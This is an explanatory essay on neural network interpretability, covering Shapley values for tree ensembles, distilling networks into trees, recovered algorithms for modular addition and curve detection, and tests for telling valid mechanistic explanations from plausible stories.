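With 30 inputs, there are over a billion sets, so going through them all is impractical. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for trees that gives exactly the same values. It sends all the sets down the tree at once. At each question, sets that contain the input it tests follow the branch that fits the delivery, while the others go down both branches, weighted by the share of the training data that went each way. Because the formula gives sets of the same size the same weight, the algorithm can record what proportion of the sets of each size reaches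 each leaf instead of tracking every set.

The computing time is proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth of the trees. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, *TLD*² is about 1.2 million. The algorithm can treat each tree separately because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the individual trees' Shapley values.

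"Exact" describes only the calculation, because *v* can reasonably be defined in more than one way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of TreeSHAP. The path-dependent version uses the shares of the training data at each question, as in the example above. The interventional version fills in unknown inputs from a reference data set. If that data set is the 20 deliveries, this version combines the long distance with the weather of each delivery, and half of them were in the rain. Revealing the distance first then raises the average to 75% instead of 80%, and the Shapley values become 32.5 points for distance and 17.5 for rain.

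The same paper notes that both have an advantage over the common practice of ranking inputs by total gain. If a change to the model makes an input matter more, the input's Shapley value can't go down, but its rank by gain can.

Shapley values don't show how the inputs interact. Suppose a formula starts at 50%, adds 32.5 points for a long delivery or subtracts 32.5 for a short one, and adds 17.5 points for rain or subtracts 17.5 for dry weather. For a long delivery in the rain, this formula gives the same prediction and the same interventional Shapley values as the tree. But for a long delivery on a dry day, the formula predicts 65% and the tree predicts 50%.

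A Shapley value is also not the effect of changing an input. Rain has a Shapley value of 17.5 points, but the tree's prediction for the same long delivery falls by 50 points if the day is dry. Like regression coefficients, Shapley values describe the model rather than the world.

### Trees that imitate networks

If trees are easier to follow than neural networks, one could try to turn a network into a tree. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents an algorithm for this called TREPAN, which grows a tree that predicts the network's outputs instead of the original labels. TREPAN can feed new inputs to the network whenever it needs more examples, so it doesn't run out of data after a few splits.

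A tree of this kind needs accuracy (its predictions are correct) and fidelity (its predictions match the network's). Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees had high fidelity and were accurate and comprehensible. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the tree was as accurate as the network. Equal accuracy alone doesn't show that the tree explains the network, because two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree in up to 20% of cases.

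*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses a different kind of tree, in which each branching point is a logistic regression that calculates the probability of going right from all the pixels of an image. Gradient descent sets the weights of all the branching points together. Each leaf contains fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the model uses the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

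They tested this on images of handwritten digits. A network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly, and a soft tree with eight levels of questions reached 94.45% when trained on the correct labels. When they mixed the network's predictions into the labels, the tree reached 96.76%. On a data set of printed letters, the same approach raised a nine-level tree from 78.0% to 81.0%, far below the 95.9% of the networks it learned from.

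Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies they report limit what it can be. The digit network was wrong on 0.79% of the images and the tree on 3.24%, so the two agreed on between about 96.0% and 97.6%. For the letters, agreement was at most 85.1%.

Parts of these trees are easy to interpret. In a smaller digit tree, one set of weights separates 3s from 8s by the ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. In a tree for the game Connect 4, the first split separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. But Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, and they write that it works "in a completely different way". Even if the tree's outputs always matched the network's, the two could still compute them by different steps.

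### An exact tree that nobody can read

A network can be converted into a tree without loss. The first section described a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3, which passes on its total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This unit becomes the question "Is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 3 greater than 0?". Once we know the answers for every unit in the first layer, the totals in the second layer are also weighted sums of the original inputs, so they give more questions of the same type. After the last question, the output is a linear formula, like a regression's.

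*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes this conversion and applies it to a small network trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The network has four units before its output, which gives 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Aytekin then removes the paths whose conditions contradict each other, such as *x* < −1.16 and *x* > 0.32, and only 5 leaves remain.

This tree helps us understand the network. For every *x* above 1, the network's output is 3.47*x* − 2.83. That is close to the correct square for 2 (4.11 instead of 4) but not for 4 (11.05 instead of 16). Anyone can check these predictions by running the network. The tree's thresholds are not symmetrical around 0, which also shows that the network has not learned that a number and its negative have the same square.

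The approach fails for larger networks because each additional unit can double the number of leaves. With 64 units in the first layer, there are up to 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion, which Aytekin calls "already intractable". Removing contradictory paths helps a lot if there are few inputs. With two inputs, the 64 questions are 64 lines that divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. But with hundreds of pixels, every combination of answers may be possible. Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches, but the smaller tree then gives no output for new inputs that would have reached those leaves. If the units use a smooth function instead of one made of straight pieces, the exact tree is infinitely wide.

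The questions are also hard to interpret. "Is the distance more than 3.5 km?" involves one quantity, but a question in the converted tree can involve every pixel of an image, each with its own weight. To understand that question, a reader has to interpret a list of weights, just as they would in the network.

The conversion also hides how the network reuses its weights. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that *M* units can represent a tree with 2^*M* leaves because the branches share weights. Writing out the tree repeats these weights across branches, so a simple pattern in the network may be much harder to see in the tree.

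A short tree may still exist if the network has learned something simple. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that extracts trees from networks in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm uses the network's internal activations as well as its outputs, and it assumes that these activations represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple, linear way. This condition concerns the network's internal workings, and we can't use the tree to check in advance whether a real network meets it.

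*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) has a more limited aim. It turns each combination of input values, together with the network's resulting decision, into a path in a tree. The tree is equivalent to the network for a given set of decisions.

Another option is to train a tree from the start. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) does this for a system that chooses maintenance work on bridges. It replaces the network that normally makes the choices with a soft tree, encourages the tree to become simpler during training, and then converts it into an ordinary tree whose questions use weighted sums of inputs. This avoids the fidelity problem because the tree itself makes the decisions. But according to the paper, if other network layers process the inputs before the tree does,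 people need a separate method to find out what the tree's questions are about.

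## Has the algorithm inside a trained neural network ever been recovered?

An exact tree can be far too large to read, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for what *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls "human-understandable algorithms". They have come close to recovering such algorithms from a few small networks and from one part of a larger one. In two cases, they understood the algorithm well enough to write working weights themselves.

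### Addition on a circle

The best-studied example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network treats each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. For each symbol, it looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer combines information from the two symbols, a layer of 512 units processes it, and the last weights give a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The network has about 227,000 weights.

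Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding places the numbers around a circle. It does so several times, with different spacings. For a spacing *k*, called a frequency, neighbouring numbers are an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/*p* apart, where *p* is 113. A number *a* then has the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The attention layer and the 512 units combine the coordinates of the two inputs, *a* and *b*:

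cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

These are standard trigonometric identities, and they give the position of the sum on the circle. The last weights then compare this position with that of each possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

For each *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights. The result is largest when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. Finally, the network adds the results for its frequencies.

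We can do this by hand for *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The correct answer is 1, the remainder of 8. For *k* = 1, the coordinates of 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those of 5 are −0.22 and −0.97. The identities give

cos(8*w*) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(8*w*) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

which are also the coordinates of 1. To score the answer 2, whose coordinates are −0.22 and 0.97, we calculate 0.62 × (−0.22) + 0.78 × 0.97 = 0.62. Doing the same for every answer and frequency gives these scores:

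| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the correct answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 still score 0.62. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding their scores makes the correct answer stand out.

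This matters more for 113 numbers, because with only *k* = 1 the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, and a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses five frequencies. If all five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6.

### Waves in the weights

If the embedding contains sines and cosines, its numbers should rise and fall in regular waves as the input goes from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues checked this with a Fourier transform, which splits a series of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant in the embedding, and five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also mattered in the rest of the network.

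The weights that lead from the 512 units to the 113 scores can be written as one table with 57,856 entries. If the explanation is correct, this table should consist of just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted these patterns, less than 0.55% of the table's original size remained. They also examined the combination of activations that feeds each pattern, which should be proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The expected wave accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation in each combination.

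The network's outputs also match the algorithm closely. There are about 1.4 million of them, one score for each of the 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 sums. Nanda and colleagues used least squares to fit the algorithm's formula to these scores, adjusting only one coefficient for each of the five frequencies. The fitted formula accounted for 95% of the variation.

Most individual units also have a recognisable role. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variation in activation. The weights from each of these units to the scores contained almost only that unit's frequency.

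All of this could still be a pattern that the network contains but doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues altered parts of the network and measured its error on sums it hadn't trained on. The error measure is logarithmic, and a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would score 4.73.

| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
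| Keep only the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten patterns | 5.27 |

The last row is the best evidence. Without the ten patterns, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability, so it can't have another way to add. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also increased the error considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

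Keeping only the ten patterns halves the error, but as with the trees that imitate networks, higher accuracy does not mean higher fidelity. The explanation covers the algorithm but leaves some noise unexplained, including much of what 79 of the units do. The errors in the first three rows are also so small that large relative changes mean little. For instance, disabling a connection that bypasses the 512 units at least tripled the error without changing the accuracy.

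### When the algorithm appeared

During training, the network soon got all of its training sums right but failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. At each stage, they measured how well the network did on its training sums without the five frequencies, and how well it did on all sums with nothing else. This revealed three phases:

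- Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely more and more on the five frequencies, although its error on new sums hardly changed.
- From pass 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared, and the error on new sums suddenly fell.

So the network had developed the algorithm before its accuracy on new sums revealed it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last two phases largely to weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights during training. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never made the jump in accuracy without weight decay or some similar restriction. However, they could not predict when the jump would come. Why gradient descent settles on waves is a further question about training.

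The finished weights barely reveal the memorisation phase, so someone who analysed only the final network could recover the algorithm without learning about that phase. Like Saphra, Nanda expects some networks to contain leftovers from early training. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said he would be very surprised if none did, but he knew of no concrete example.

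### Weights from a formula

Someone who understands how a network adds should be able to choose its weights without training it. Gromov (2023) did this in *Grokking modular arithmetic* for a simpler network with a single layer of units and no attention. Each unit squares the weighted sum of its inputs.

In Gromov's formula, every unit has a frequency *k*. It responds to the first number *n*, responds to the second number *m*, and contributes to the score of each answer *q* with these weights:

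first number: cos(2π*kn*/*p* + *φ*₁)

second number: cos(2π*km*/*p* + *φ*₂)

answer: cos(2π*kq*/*p* + *φ*₃)

The numbers *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ shift the waves sideways. They vary randomly from unit to unit, but *φ*₃ must equal *φ*₁ + *φ*₂.

The trigonometric identities require multiplication, which squaring provides. The square of *x* + *y* is *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*, and when *x* and *y* are cosines of two angles, 2*xy* is the cosine of the sum of the angles plus the cosine of their difference. In the earlier example, with *p* = 7, *k* = 1, inputs 3 and 5, and no shifts, the unit's total is −0.90 − 0.22 = −1.12, and its square is 1.26. Of this, 0.62 is the cosine we calculated for the position of the sum, and the remaining 0.64 is of no use.

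The shifts remove this remainder. When the unit's activation is multiplied by its answer weight, *φ*₃ exactly cancels *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ in the useful term, which becomes half of cos(2π*k*(*n* + *m* − *q*)/*p*), the score from the algorithm above. Every other term still has a random shift. Across many units, the useful terms add up, while the others are about as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel. The network makes fewer mistakes as units are added, and with enough units it gets every sum right. In Gromov's experiments, the same weights also worked with the more common units that replace negative totals with zero, but these networks needed more units.

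Gromov then trained networks of this kind from random weights and compared them with the formula. The trained weights also formed waves, and *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ − *φ*₃ was close to 0 for most units. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than the formula needs, because training can produce shifts that cancel better than random ones. They also contained some noise that the formula doesn't have.

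Gromov concludes that what these networks learn is completely interpretable. This is true of the general form of the weights, but the formula doesn't predict any particular weight because the shifts are different in each unit. Not every detail carries over to other networks that do the same task, either. Gromov's networks use all the available frequencies, whereas the transformer relies on five. Gromov's networks also made the sudden jump in accuracy under plain gradient descent without weight decay, so grokking doesn't always require weight decay.

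The formula also works for some related tasks. Replacing *n* and *m* in the weights with their squares lets the network compute *n*² + *m*² modulo *p*. For (*n* + *m*)², the formula gets only about half the answers right, because it requires a square root and there are usually two. The trained network's activations show both roots. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although networks learn it. For *n*³ + *nm*² + *m*, there may be no algorithm to recover, since a network trained on 90% of the cases got no more than 1% of the others right. Gromov could not predict which functions a network would learn.

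### From one sum to a family of algorithms

Later work extends these results to other calculations. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a formula for adding more than two numbers. In a test with four numbers modulo 11, a trained network with 5,000 units developed weights of a similar form. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalises the transformer's cosine rule to other group operations, such as carrying out one rotation or shuffle after another.

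Transformers trained on ordinary multi-digit addition learn a different algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found that these models split the task into a separate stream for each digit and use different algorithms for different positions. Even for modular addition, networks can learn at least two algorithms, which researchers call the "Clock" and the "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that networks trained on this task share a more abstract algorithm. Finding a shared algorithm is a more ambitious kind of recovery than working out the algorithm in a single network.

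### Ten units that detect curves

A network that classifies photographs is a harder test, because there is no textbook formula for recognising a dog. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one such network, InceptionV1. They claimed that each unit detects curves of a particular orientation, although nobody had trained the units to do this.

To test the claim, they used gradient descent to create images that activated a unit as strongly as possible, and the images always contained curves. They also drew artificial curves, some of which activated a unit 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The units responded to curves of many sizes and colours, but as a curve rotated away from the orientation that activated a unit most, that unit's activation faded and a neighbouring unit's rose. Sharp angles activated the units less than curves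 did, and rounding the angles increased the activation.

Cammarata also sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the units. The patches with the strongest activations were almost all curves. But weak activations are far more common, and many came from patches he had not labelled as curves. When the researchers accounted for both the strength and frequency of activations, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total activation. They suspected that most of the rest came from labelling errors and noisy images, and a closer look did reveal faint curves in many of the patches. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves more room for doubt than any of the results for modular addition. The units were also fragile, since changes to a drawn curve that a person would barely notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

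These tests show what the units respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how those responses arise. Early layers detect edges and short lines, and later layers assemble these into curves. A curve unit has positive weights for lines that run along its preferred curve, so it activates when several of them are in the right places. The ten units work in the same way at different angles, so understanding one makes the others much easier to understand.

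The researchers then built a network with the same design by setting its weights by hand. They compared its units with the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations and found that the artificial units "approximate the natural ones". In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Nanda writes that the circuit has roughly 50,000 weights and that putting the handmade units into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" restored its original performance. He asks how much of the performance such a replacement can recover and whether someone could write a version that also handles colour.

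So the match is good but rough, and the handmade units are simpler than the originals. The preferred orientations of the ten units also leave gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues partly attribute to other units that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors in these gaps, using a method that looks for features spread across several units.

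### What sceptics make of these cases

The recovered algorithms show that not every account of a neural network's weights is guesswork. But a sceptic could still argue that modular addition is just one of the pockets of simplicity that Wolfram allows for.

The successes share features that favour this view. The tasks are small, and modular addition has a compact mathematical solution that researchers could recognise once they saw waves in the weights. They might have failed if the network had used unfamiliar mathematics or many small rules of thumb. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

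This criticism applies less to curve detection. Cammarata and colleagues describe it as an arguably unsolved problem in traditional computer vision, so they had no ready-made solution to look for. But their explanation is less exact than the one for addition, and a sceptic would expect explanations to become less exact as tasks become less mathematical.

Researchers have also recovered a rule that someone had deliberately hidden from them. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a small network that sorts images into two classes. The solvers worked out that it puts images that closely resemble a particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture, in one class and all other images in the other. Inside the network, they found one group of units for each of the two resemblances. Their rule matched the network's output on 96.2% of images, but the correct labels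 matched it about as often, on 95.6% of test images. The solvers had discovered what the network was supposed to do and the main steps it used, but their rule does little to explain its mistakes.

Recovering an algorithm by hand also takes a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the ten curve units and spent months on them. They say the long investigation was optional, because they had understood the basics at first glance and this is usually possible for other groups of units too. But a glance can't rule out that a unit has a second function or show how it fails. If a reliable explanation takes months for ten units, nobody can produce one by hand for a model with billions of weights. Nanda and colleagues therefore consider automation necessary. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies one possible form of automation,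 in which a language model receives a network's weights as text and can't run the network.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) criticises mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical principles. This describes the work on curve detectors well, since much of it consists of looking at pictures and deciding whether they show curves. It is less true of modular addition, where the explanation is a formula and anyone can calculate how much it leaves unexplained. The paper does predict, though, that a theory of training will help people understand networks by explaining how and why mechanisms form.

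Some researchers avoid having to recover an algorithm by building the network from one they already know. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to recognising textures, such as the surfaces of different materials. Before training, the network's weights exactly implement a known procedure for calculating image statistics. Training then adjusts the weights but keeps them close to their starting values, so the original interpretation remains roughly valid.

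Zhang and colleagues chose this approach because ordinary training can move the weights so far that they no longer have any clear relation to the algorithm, even if the network's layers still correspond to its steps. They therefore distinguish explanations that apply to every network with a certain design from those that depend on the particular weights. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is of the second kind, because it names the five frequencies that one trained network uses, and a network with the same design but random weights would fail all their tests. Building the algorithm in makes such an explanation easier to obtain, but only for tasks that people already know how to solve at least approximately, and it doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

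## How can a correct explanation be told from a plausible story?

Nanda and colleagues could compare their network's weights with a formula, but most explanations of neural networks are sentences such as "this unit detects curves", which can sound right even when they are wrong. Researchers have developed several tests for such claims, but a wrong explanation can pass any single one.

### Claims that nothing could contradict

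Researchers inside the field also accuse it of guesswork. Leavitt and his co-author Ari Morcos argue that it relies on intuition partly because a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network, even if the picture misrepresents it. The kind of image that Cammarata and colleagues created for their curve detectors can mislead in this way. For a unit that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television, such an image may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that normally activate the unit.

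Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a vague claim in steps, using the example of selective units, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. Nobody can refute the claim that selective units are "the foundation" of a network, because it is unclear what would count against it. The claim that a network contains selective units can be tested, but finding a few means little if some would exist by chance. A better claim is that removing selective units will lower the network's accuracy.

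In the strongest tests of an explanation, researchers predict how large an effect will be and include a rival hypothesis. For example, if a unit is selective for curves, removing it should lower the accuracy for round objects in proportion to how selective it is. A rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves by a combination of units. In that case, removing the combination should do more damage than removing single units.

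Removing part of a network can show that a plausible explanation of that part is wrong. One network trained to predict text contained a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked the text's sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later experiment in which removing this neuron hardly affected the network's ability to recognise sentiment.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A good way to check a method is to try it on something people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours".

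"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor in turn from a simulated chip to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, but the experiment didn't show this. Someone who didn't know the chip might wrongly conclude that some of its transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

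Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another analysis found the chip's clock signal, but that doesn't explain how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording treat this as a warning, not as proof that the methods are useless. They suggest they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. They also say the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone could hypothesise it. Nanda and colleagues were closer to this situation with modular addition, where they had a specific algorithm to test.

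### What a valid explanation needs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- It is about the network itself, not about a larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It describes a chain of causes from input to output without gaps.
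- It is falsifiable.

The claim "this is a Donkey Kong transistor" refers to a real part and could turn out to be false, but it doesn't explain any of the steps that connect the transistor to the game.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more exact explanation than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly. So there may be no single best explanation for everyone, but an explanation can still be wrong once its purpose is fixed.

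They also adopt three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the network must use this information, and it must be possible to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. Researchers usually test the first criterion by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from the activations. Testing the other two requires changing the activations.

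### Removing a part

Ablation replaces the activation of a unit or a larger part, often with zero or its average, and measures how the output changes. If the output gets worse, the network depended on that part in some way. If the output doesn't change, the part may still have been doing something.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show how removing one unit at a time can mislead. The input is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. Setting either unit to 0 doesn't change the output because the other still copies the input, so we might conclude that neither matters. But if both are set to 0, the output is always 0. Large networks have similar backups that compensate when a component is removed, which researchers call the "hydra effect".

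Ablating a part of the network by setting its output to zero can also exaggerate that part's importance. The rest of the network may never have received a zero from it in training, so the drop in performance may come from the unusual value rather than the missing information.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a unit shows how a network performs without something it learned, but not whether it needed to learn it. So they trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class of images. These networks worked about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better, so selectivity was largely unnecessary.

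### A score for a circuit

Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, a circuit, does a particular task. To test this, they ablate everything else and calculate a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

"Full" is the whole network's performance, "circuit" is its performance with only the circuit intact, and "empty" is its performance with everything ablated. Suppose the whole network scores the correct answer 4.0 points higher than the wrong one on average. This lead is 3.4 points with only the circuit intact and 0.4 points with everything ablated. The faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.83, so the circuit preserves 83% of the lead that the network adds.

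If the circuit had a lead of 4.6 points, its faithfulness would be 1.17. It would do better than the whole network because the parts we removed had been reducing the correct answer's lead. A circuit that scores 1.17 explains the network no better than one that scores 0.83, since both scores are 0.17 away from 1.

An average can also hide large errors. A circuit with a lead of 8 points on half of the inputs and none on the other half has an average lead of 4.0. This matches the full model's average, so the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness of 1, although its lead is wrong on every input. The values used to replace the ablated activations can also affect the score, because they can change both "circuit" and "empty".

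In the two-unit network, A and B each reproduce every output on their own. Both circuits get a faithfulness score of 1, so the score can't show that the network uses both units.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

In another test, we run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. In the two-unit network, the output for an input of 0 is 0. If we give A the activation it has for an input of 1, the output becomes 1. If B alone determined the output, it would have stayed at 0. The same swap with B refutes the claim that A alone determines the output, so only the explanation with both units fits the results.

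Swapping activations between inputs can test what a part of a network represents as well as whether it matters. Suppose we think one part of a modular addition network stores the sum as a position on a circle. If we run the network on 3 + 5 modulo 7 and insert that part's activations from 2 + 2, the answer should change from 1 to 4. A change to 6 would confirm that the part matters but refute the explanation.

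Swaps have weaknesses too. Their results depend on which pairs of inputs researchers choose. Swapping a combination of units may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which a flexible enough search found combinations that passed the test even though the network did not implement the proposed algorithm.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes common problems with using such interventions to repair a model. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, the same change may work for one input and fail for a similar one, and different features may appear to control the same behaviour. But the paper also reports that strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved a code-writing model's performance on tasks that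 required these expressions.

### Many swaps at once

Causal scrubbing extends swapping to test a whole explanation. Researchers must specify what information each part of the model carries, then randomise everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct.

Suppose we think a network predicts late deliveries using two parts, one representing only whether the distance is over 3.5 km and the other only whether it is raining. To test this on a 5 km delivery in the rain, we replace the first part's activations with those from any delivery over 3.5 km, such as a 9 km trip on a dry day. We replace the second part's activations with those from any rainy delivery, and all other activations with those from randomly chosen deliveries. If the explanation is right, the predictions should be as accurate as before. They will get worse if the first part also distinguishes 5 km from 9 km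 and the network uses this difference.

Replacing everything the explanation says doesn't matter, then checking that the outputs stay the same, is a stricter test than a single swap because it checks that nothing else matters. But an explanation can pass by claiming very little. One that says every detail of the input may matter to every part of the model allows no replacements, so the outputs can't change. Two errors can also cancel out in the average, which is a reason to check individual predictions as well.

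### Inputs that separate two explanations

All of these tests depend on the inputs researchers use. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose one unit makes it choose the masculine form. If all the doctors in our test sentences are men and all the men are doctors, we can't tell whether the unit detects doctors or men. Only a unit that detects doctors would suggest that the network is biased.

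To tell the two explanations apart, we need sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not, because the explanations predict different activations for those sentences. More examples of the kind we already have won't help.

The problem also occurs in practice. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

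An explanation meant for people should also help them predict what the network will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments with maps that highlight the important parts of an image. The maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers in one experiment and helped only slightly in the other. Such maps may still be accurate, but they did little to help people understand the network.

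### Networks with an answer key

Passing these tests would be more convincing if we knew how often wrong explanations pass them. Some researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the transformer and compare the explanation it produces with the program.

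Compiled weights may be much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on compiled weights could fail on trained ones. InterpBench addresses this with networks trained to follow a known algorithm. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, compares methods for finding circuits and for locating particular variables in a network's activations. For ordinary language models, where the correct explanation isn't known, such comparisons have to rely on measures like faithfulness.

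In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool meant to split activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They planted features directly in artificial activations by creating 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combining about 20 of them to make each activation. They then checked whether four types of autoencoder could find these directions.

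| Type | Planted directions recovered, equally common features | Planted directions recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Three other types | almost none | 7–9% |

In the harder version, where some features were rare, all four types recovered almost only the most common features. Each still accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which would have looked like a reasonable result without the answer key. In the easier version, one of the three weaker types accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

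This shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well with the wrong features. The share of features that autoencoders find in a real language model may differ from the 7% and 43% found here, because nobody knows whether real activations are sums of random directions like these.

### Networks that have learned nothing

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers can still test a method by applying it to a network that has nothing to explain. A failure of this check is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

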